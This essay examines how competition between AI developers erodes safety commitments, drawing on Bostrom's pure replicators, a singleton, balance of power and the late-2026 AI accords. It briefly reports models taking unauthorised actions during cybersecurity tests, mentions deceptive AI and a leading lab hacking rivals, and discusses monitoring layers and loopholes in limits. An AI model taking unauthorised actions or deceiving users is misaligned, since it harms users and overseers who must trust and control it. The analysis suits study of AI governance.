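The developers who decide which models to keep running also compete with each other. Several have promised to test their models for dangers, to hold back unsafe ones, or to serve the public as well as their shareholders. Keeping such promises is a form of diversion, since it uses staff, computing power and time that a rival can put into a stronger model. A careful firm could therefore fall behind careless ones. It could also keep its place by dropping its promises, and they would then disappear without any firm failing.

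### Two kinds of safety cost

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that making an AI system safe can lose its developer money, speed or capability. The first comes from getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal. Training a system to do good, for example, takes more work than training it to get clicks, because goodness is harder to measure. The second comes from the goal itself. An AI that refuses to deceive people will lose some sales to one that deceives them, even if its developer gave up nothing in training it to refuse.

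Research can reduce the resources an AI needs to follow a goal such as honesty, perhaps to nothing. It can't remove the need to give up some advantages, because an AI that deceived people whenever it was useful would no longer have that goal. Many safeguards both use resources and give up advantages. A firm that stops its model from helping to make biological weapons loses some customers and needs computing power to recognise such requests.

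Anthropic faced the second kind of cost in February 2026, when it refused to agree that the US government could use its Claude models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

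The lost contract was small. The Pentagon had agreed in 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million, which is about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The label could do more damage, since Anthropic warns investors that other customers may delay purchases or not buy at all. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

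### What safeguards cost

Estimates of how much reasoning ability a model loses through safety training vary widely. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took a model that reasons step by step and trained it to refuse harmful requests. When they used short refusals as examples, the model almost stopped giving harmful answers, but its average score on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points. When the examples included reasoning about safety before each refusal, the score fell by only about 7 points, but the model still gave many harmful answers. Huang's team added safety training to a finished model. A developer who includes it from the start may lose less reasoning ability.

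Anthropic has published figures for classifiers meant for commercial use, AI systems that read requests and answers and block help with dangerous weapons. The version it described in January 2025 raised computing use by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. A version from January 2026 raised computing use by only about 1 percent.

We can use the share formula to estimate how much this improvement matters. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would double it in about 5.6 months. Suppose two firms grow at this pace, computing power limits their growth, and only one of them uses the classifiers.

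| What the careful firm does | Reduction in growth | Time for its size to halve relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 23.7% more computing power per answer | 19% | 2.4 years |
| Uses 1% more computing power per answer | 1% | 47 years |
| Adds two weeks to each 18-week development cycle | 10% | 4.7 years |
| Tests for two weeks while it develops the next model | None after the first delay | Never; it stays 5.5% smaller |

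The last two rows show that the effect of two weeks of testing depends on whether it delays work on the next model. If it does, the delays add up and the firm falls further behind with every cycle. Otherwise, the firm stays two weeks behind.

Safeguards would slow a firm's growth more if it could grow only by reinvesting profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, so safeguards that cost 1 percent of revenue would take about an eleventh of its operating profit. With that loss, the firm's size relative to its rival's would halve in about five years instead of 47. But Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, so a lack of profit is not limiting its growth at present.

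Safeguards cause a firm to lose market share only if it spends a larger fraction of its resources on them than its rivals do. In its account of the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it introduced its safeguards against weapons at "reasonable costs" and that some other companies have installed similar classifiers.

Firms seldom publish how much of their staff or computing power goes to safety, but in July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, never received it. A firm that steadily diverted 20 percent of its resources from growth would halve in size relative to an otherwise equal rival every time the rival doubled five times. OpenAI promised less than that, because the promise did not cover computing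 power it bought later.

### When safety helps a firm grow

Some safety work improves AI products. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used people's ratings to train language models to follow instructions, a method that grew partly out of safety research. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But when such models depart from those intentions, the consequences can be worse. Carelessness can also slow a firm down. In 2026, both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions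 during cybersecurity tests.

A reputation for safety may help with hiring and sales. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain part of that, but so may its rapid growth. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer after refusing its terms, but the refusal seems to have attracted private customers. CNBC reported after the refusal that Anthropic's Claude app had reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

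These rewards protect the commitments that outsiders can see. Customers notice when a model ignores their instructions, and job applicants notice a public stand against surveillance. Neither group can easily tell whether a firm has cut back on guarding its models against theft or testing for rare disasters. A firm under pressure can reduce that work and keep its reputation, at least until something goes wrong.

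### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Written policies are easier to check. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

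The clause makes competition an explicit reason to relax safeguards, but it also has a safety rationale. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a model without safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards stop only people who don't think to switch. The last condition prevents firms from relaxing their safeguards indefinitely, because every firm that followed such a rule would keep stronger safeguards than the least careful firm. But a single careless firm could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than its own.

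The same update moved the risks of AI persuasion out of the framework and left them to other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. OpenAI's explanation is that the framework should cover harms that are sudden or impossible to remedy. The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI says its models now improve so often that it needs automated tests to keep up. That is a good reason to automate tests, but OpenAI also decides how often to release models, and that is a competitive decision.

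Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

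Anthropic gives other reasons too. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they did not. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and a long laboratory trial left it unclear how much they would help someone make a weapon. Governments had also acted slowly. Anthropic might have been unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place without help from others, and it cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible".

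Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Staff knew that finding a sufficiently dangerous capability could force the company to stop work, so they felt strong pressure not to find one. He thinks the change corrected a design flaw, and he had argued for it for about a year.

Most of these reasons still depend on competition. A firm that could wait without falling behind would not need to know exactly when a model became dangerous, because it could stop while it found out. If a model required an impossible security standard, the firm could choose not to build it. Waiting was unattractive mainly because others would carry on. Unclear tests would probably have led to some rewriting anyway, but they don't explain why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone. The company says the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the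 promise in advance, as Bostrom thought groups that expected to lose might do.

| Change | Evidence of competition | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | A rival's release is the stated trigger | Safeguards prevent less harm once an unprotected model is available |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion leaves the framework | Fewer requirements before release | The framework now covers sudden or irreversible harms |
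| Anthropic, May 2025: its security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The standard took effect the same month | Anthropic saw more danger from many outside users than from a few employees |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no promise to pause alone | Anthropic gives competition as a reason | Unclear tests, and security that no firm can achieve alone |
| Anthropic, April 2026: its trust can request outside review of risk reports | None, since this adds oversight | Outside review makes the reports more credible |

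The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals. These duties take far less time than a pause, which Karnofsky thought might have lasted years. Competition should first wear away the commitments that delay a firm most. This case fits that expectation, but one firm's policy is weak evidence for a general rule.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments. GovAI, a research group, is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a firm won't keep. But it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Firms have copied each other before, though in adopting commitments rather than weakening them. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in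 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones.

### Staying at the frontier

Many people at careful firms believe they must keep up with the most advanced developers to have any influence, and that if they stop, someone less careful will take their place. Their strategy is a form of postponement, in which the firm competes at nearly full speed now so it can use its lead for safety once the most dangerous systems arrive.

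Under its policy, Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate its research or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

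The time to switch may never come, because firms that race hard can stay close together. A firm with a two-month lead can use at most those two months for safety. If nobody gets clearly ahead and some rivals remain careless, neither promise to delay ever applies. The careful firm would then have given up little growth for safety at any stage.

Whether the firm should still take part depends on how much its presence changes the race. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of being the first to build a self-improving AI, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it wins and 20 percent if a rival does. Taking part then lowers the risk from 20 percent to 17 percent. But if one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds more than 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the firm should stay out. Taking part also doesn't lower the risk if the firm is wrong to think it is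 more careful than its rivals.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing to be first because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because each would lose too much by falling behind.

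Nolan reports that two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic partly agreed. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These are only opinions about motives, but they carry some weight because they reflect badly on the researchers' own employer.

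In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In an essay for the publication Transformer, he rejects the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it must get there before the others (Bengio 2026). He argues that none of them is ready to build such AI safely. If he is right, the risk in the example above is about as high whoever wins, so a careful firm gains little by racing.

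Bengio grants that people inside the companies have information and resources that others lack. He offers an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, which is a large sum for a non-profit but only about 0.15 percent of what Anthropic has on hand. People who leave the companies can say and do things they couldn't before, but they will have far less influence over the most advanced models.

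If the people who most want to slow down leave a firm, those who remain will on average be less keen to do so, and the firm may no longer want to use its lead for safety when it has the chance. But departures can also strengthen outside checks, as with Benton, who was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

The heads of the firms accept much of Bengio's case. He writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his at the UN Security Council. But OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing for its share sale to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. So the firms disagree with Bengio mainly about whether one firm should act alone.

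### What Anthropic's ownership structure protects

Shareholders may also put pressure on AI firms, and Anthropic has designed its shares to limit that pressure. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law therefore requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic divides its votes among five classes of shares.

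| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | One share with 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

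An investor who wanted Anthropic to spend less on safety could buy every Class A share and still be unable to change its board. That largely removes the danger of a hostile takeover. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share follows the votes of public shareholders, which gives outside investors more power.

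Protection from shareholders need not slow a firm's growth. Lichtenberg cites research by the economist Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Multiple share classes may not have caused the better returns, because the most promising companies can more easily persuade investors to accept them.

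Anthropic has also put shares worth about 5 percent of the company into a Public Benefit Fund. This reduces the other owners' stakes but takes no staff or computing power away from the business. It does not make the company fall steadily further behind its rivals, as a yearly diversion of 5 percent would.

The structure protects whatever the people in control want, whether or not that is safety. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its trustees include the head of a global health charity and a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

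It offers no protection from customers or suppliers. Anthropic must pay for billions of dollars' worth of computing power, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

Fixed costs make lost sales more damaging. Suppose a firm takes in $100 million, spends $60 million on computing and $29 million on everything else, and makes a profit of $11 million. It then refuses certain uses of its model and loses 5 percent of its sales. If it can also cut its computing bill by 5 percent, its profit falls to $9 million. If it has to pay the full bill, its profit falls to $6 million, so the refusal costs it almost half its profit.

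The structure also cannot hold back rivals. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central business plan as building AI that improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to competitors if the plan fails. That expectation and the company's computing bills could push it to move faster even if no shareholder can force it to.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that competition might also weaken human control even if every firm solved the technical problem of making AI follow its owner's goals. Like Dafoe, they think states have served people partly because states needed them, and they say the same of economies and cultures. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, for example, and firms need workers and customers.

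Firms and governments that replace people with AI to match rivals have less reason to keep people satisfied, and strikes and protests lose much of their force. In 2024, about 84 percent of US federal revenue came from individual income and payroll taxes. A government that could raise the same money from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now. Wealth from AI could also buy political influence and shape what people read and watch. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, even if no AI system planned to take power.

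AI companies already show the early stages of this process. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also warns that, as a result, it could lose track of what happens in its own operations. This is evidence that firms hand over work before they can fully check it, but it doesn't show that people will be unable to take the work back.

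Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts this outcome is plausible if developers can cheaply make AI systems do what their owners want. People with loyal and very capable AI advisers would see the danger coming and could use those advisers to prevent it. He thinks a more likely problem is that a few owners of AI would gain power over everyone else.

Kulveit has replied that such answers often move the problem to another institution. People trust the government to correct the economy, or voters to correct the government, but the argument applies to them too. Retired people do little paid work and still have a lot of political power, but governments depend on younger workers, most of whom expect to retire one day, and full automation would remove that support.

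Carlsmith's second kind of safety cost helps explain why loyal AI might not be enough. An owner may want people to keep making important decisions, and a perfectly loyal AI adviser may correctly warn that this will lose business to rivals. If each owner has to decide alone, they may all hand control to AI even though they would prefer that nobody did. Greenblatt's objection is much stronger if the advisers can also help owners and governments reach and enforce agreements.

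## What arrangements protect agents with other ends?

An agreement that slows all competitors equally leaves their shares unchanged, so nobody falls behind by keeping it. Bostrom thinks protecting agents with other ends from pure replicators would take a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. He considers either preventing pure replicators from arising or changing the conditions of competition so that pure replication no longer spreads fastest.

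### Preventing pure replicators

Random copying errors are relatively easy to prevent. Engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any change would destroy the machine, and doctors could screen embryos for unwanted mutations. For changes that come with learning and new abilities, Bostrom suggests a "safety pact". Before an upload modifies itself, it gives a trusted friend, or an unmodified copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the result is someone it would not have wanted to become. But the friend or copy then has to judge a mind that may be cleverer than its own.

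A society could also ban self-improvement and social experiments altogether, but Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would not be worth having. The ban also would not deal with people who already want to multiply above all else. They would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no ethical way to bring that about. He would use prevention only in particular cases, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

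### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom fears the outsourcing of mental abilities, but he would rather governments tax it than ban it, because it is often the most efficient way to get work done. He would also subsidise minds that keep interests beyond work. People would then outsource only where the return was greatest.

The share formula gives the tax on pure replicators that would stop mixed agents from losing share. Suppose that growth is proportional to reinvestment and that mixed agents divert a fraction *c* of what they could reinvest to other ends. If pure replicators grow at rate *r*, mixed agents grow at (1 − *c*)*r*. A tax that takes the same fraction *c* of what pure replicators would reinvest lowers their growth rate to (1 − *c*)*r* as well, so the shares stop changing.

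The table assumes that the two sides start equal and that mixed agents divert 10 percent. It counts doublings of a pure replicator that pays no levy.

| Levy on pure replicators | Mixed agents' share after 10 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10%, and all of them pay | 50% | 50% |
| 10%, but one in a hundred escapes | 49.8% | 8% |
| 10%, but half of them escape | 40% | 0.2% |
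| 1%, all of them pay, and mixed agents receive the money | 37% | 9% |

If half of the replicators escape the levy, it only delays the outcome by about ten doublings. That is about 230 years in an economy growing 3 percent a year, but ten days for digital minds that double daily. The replicators that escape also outgrow those that pay, so evasion becomes more common over time.

The last row shows that a small levy can be enough to save mixed agents from disappearing if they receive the revenue. As they become scarcer, each gets a larger payment, until they grow as fast as the replicators. For a levy τ smaller than *c*, their holdings settle at

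mixed agents' holdings ÷ pure replicators' holdings = τ(1 − c) ÷ (c − τ)

If replicators pay a levy of 1 percent and the other agents divert 10 percent of their resources to other ends, the levy can sustain a population of those agents one tenth the size of the replicators', or 9 percent of the total. This works only if no replicator escapes the levy, because otherwise those that pay would dwindle, and so would the revenue.

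A levy on reinvestment would also fall on mixed agents that postpone their other ends, because they reinvest everything until they start spending on those ends. The government could repay them then, but it would have to decide which spending qualifies. It could leave many replicators alone. Bostrom compares harmless replicators to other species that people find useful, and would restrain only those that shrink the space in which mixed agents can live.

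Bostrom argues that people who value mixed agents may not pay for their survival without a tax, because that survival is a public good, which everyone who cares about it enjoys whether or not they contribute. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to know that minds like theirs will still exist in the far future, and $10 million would secure this. Then $10 from each person would be enough. But no single $10 makes a noticeable difference, so each person may spend it on something else, and the minds would disappear even though everyone would have preferred that they all pay.

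Enforcing property rights would protect only what mixed agents already own. A law could also divide unclaimed territory in advance to remove the advantage of arriving first, but somebody would have to enforce it against the fastest settlers.

### Why local protection fails

Bostrom argues that a country can't solve the problem alone, because selection would start again between countries. Suppose that a country protects its mixed agents from its own replicators with a levy that holds all residents to 90 percent of the maximum growth rate, while a neighbour full of pure replicators has no levy. Every time the neighbour doubles ten times, the country's size relative to it halves. Even if the country starts ten times as large, the neighbour overtakes it after about 33 doublings.

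The country might survive this relative loss, since small states today often live safely beside much larger ones, but its survival would depend on its neighbour's restraint.

Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a widely shared moral code would qualify if it included provisions for its own enforcement. Because a singleton would have no outside competitors, it could favour mixed agents without falling behind, and otherwise interfere very little in people's lives.

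A singleton might also emerge from war. Bostrom does not expect mixed agents and pure replicators to fight on opposite sides, because each coalition would want allies. Some mixed agents could trade their support for a guarantee of safety, which the winners would have to honour if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. He regards war as a destructive and dangerous way to reach an order that people could create directly.

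Distance would make it hard for any singleton that settles space to control its colonies. Bostrom proposes giving every colony a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, with checks that improve as technology does. If each generation in a single line of colonies had a 1 percent chance of losing the desire, the line would have a 63 percent chance of losing it within 100 generations. Halving the chance with each generation would keep the total risk below 2 percent. But if the number of colonies also doubled each generation, the expected number of defections would stay the same from one generation to the next, so the checks would have to improve faster than the colonies multiplied to keep the total risk low.

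### How hives and bodies restrain their members

Beehives and animal bodies already hold back members that could gain by multiplying at the group's expense. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares more genes with her own sons than with the queen's, so she would benefit from laying, but the other workers usually eat her eggs.

They do this without a central authority, because each worker benefits from policing the others. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's sons averages

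1/8 + 1/(4n)

where *n* is the number of males the queen has mated with, if they father equal numbers of workers. This falls below 1/4 once *n* is more than two. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so a worker does better by helping the queen's sons replace those of her fellow workers. Workers lay about 7 percent of the eggs that could become males, but only about 0.1 percent of adult males are workers' sons.

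In 2006 the biologists Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. They found that fewer workers tried to reproduce in species where policing was more effective. So besides removing eggs, policing leaves workers with less to gain from laying them. Bostrom wants taxes to change incentives in a similar way.

Policing fails against the Cape honeybee of South Africa. Its workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, nearly exact copies of their mothers. After beekeepers moved Cape bees north in 1990, the descendants of a single worker spread through the hives of another subspecies. These bees do little of the colony's work, and their eggs often escape policing. An infested colony eventually collapses, and the parasites move on to other colonies.

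Cancer is a similar failure inside a body, where a line of cells escapes the controls on its growth. Large animals have more cells that could escape, so without better defences they should get far more cancer. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated that about 5 percent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 percent of humans. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps damaged cells destroy themselves, while humans have one. After exposure to radiation, elephant blood cells destroyed themselves about twice as often as human ones.

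This protection is incomplete. In 2025 George Butler and colleagues compared 263 species of land vertebrates and found that larger ones do get more tumours. A tumour normally dies with its host, and the host's young each start from a single cell, so cancer has to begin again in every generation. A permanent society would not have this advantage. A facial cancer in Tasmanian devils avoids dying with its host by passing from one animal to another through bites, and it has reduced their numbers by around 80 percent since the 1990s. Both the bees and the devils suffered most from a lineage that could move from group to group, which is the weakness Bostrom sees in local protection.

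### The dangers of central control

Carlsmith favours some limits on pure replicators but worries about what enforcing them would involve. Selection happens at many levels, including between firms, departments and ideas, so an authority would have to watch all of them and its own officials too. Selection pressure would also keep returning. For example, someone who first seeks money as a means to other ends may come to want it for itself, and so gain an edge over those who spend it.

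People who call for such an authority also tend to imagine the version they would like best. Carlsmith warns that they might instead get a totalitarian or merely incompetent one that crushes newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do. He compares this danger to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. Limiting only pure replicators would require less power than limiting competition in general, but an authority able to enforce such limits could extend them to its critics. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

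Hanson adds that even a well-meaning world government might decay. Large organisations and complex software often become harder to change as they age, and younger rivals eventually replace them. A world government would have no rival to replace it, and its mistakes would affect everyone. If any government has a 1 percent chance per century of adopting a ruinous policy, a single world government would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within 10,000 years. Ten independent governments would be extremely unlikely to all do so in the same century.

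Hanson also expects a world government to resist settling other stars, because distant colonies could escape its control and later return as competitors. A government that did this would give up most of the resources that Bostrom hoped to save from pure replicators. Bostrom replies that a singleton could delay settlement until it had a reliable way to keep colonies loyal, and that it could allow experiments and step in only if they went badly. But the longer it waited, the more it would need the ability to correct itself, which Hanson doubts it would have.

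### Many balanced powers

Millidge prefers a world in which many AI systems of roughly equal power keep each other in check. A single ruling AI would need the right values from the start, because nobody could correct it later. With many AIs, developers can learn from the failures of early systems and build better ones. Just as societies survive having some criminals, such a world could survive a few systems with bad values, as long as the rest can work together and attack is not much easier than defence.

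Whether such a balance is possible depends partly on how quickly AI can improve itself. To dominate its rivals, a leading system would have to double its abilities in much less time than they need to catch up. If training each successor takes three to six months, a developer with a two-month lead can't finish even one before its rivals reach its current level. Millidge thinks this makes a single winner less likely, but faster methods of self-improvement could change that. The leader might also use its head start to sabotage rival laboratories by hacking their computers.

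A balance of power protects agents with ends beyond replication better from conquest than from gradually falling behind. If one power let pure replicators multiply freely, the others would have to respond or slowly fall behind it, as in Bostrom's argument about countries. The powers could agree on common limits and punish any member that broke them. But an alliance strong enough to do this permanently would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Millidge and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about how evenly to spread the power to enforce rules, and less about whether rules are needed.

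### AI agreements in late 2026

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

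The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord contained no penalties or deadlines. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Chinese developers are not part of it either.

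In December the companies set deadlines of December 31 for forming the internal teams and hiring auditors, and January 31, 2027, for having minimum standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are the companies' own, which the White House calls "minimum internal standards" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), so a company with weak standards could meet them easily. Worker bees that destroy eggs in their hive benefit from doing so, whereas an auditor hired by the company it inspects has a reason to keep its client happy.

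All six companies take on similar work under the accord, so it should hardly change their relative positions. That probably made it easier to sign. But it doesn't require any of them to slow down, so it does little to relieve the pressure that Anthropic cited when it gave up its promise to pause alone.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further on November 30, proposing that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that each prove its safeguards work before passing the next limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). So far the limits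 are a non-binding proposal.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring the limits partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in perplexity can matter a great deal.

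Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that each company tests on its own code, so their scores aren't comparable. A limit on perplexity would also cover only the first stage of training. Companies could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful outputs, and Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief gives an example from his figures. A limit on perplexity would not have distinguished between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, because both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability.

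This is the same problem as with a levy that half the replicators escape, except that here every company could escape by moving its effort to another stage. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would make such a move easier to detect. The OpenAI essays name no outside body to check compliance. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". If so, a company can pause alone for a while, but the competitive disadvantage is a reason not to do it often.

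Only governments could bind the developers in both the United States and China. Axios reported that in September the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, and neither government has announced a way to check compliance. The agreement would not limit how fast companies in either country develop AI, and it does not cover other countries. A treaty that did limit development would come closer to the alliance of leading powers that Bostrom had in mind, but each side would need a way to check whether the other was complying.
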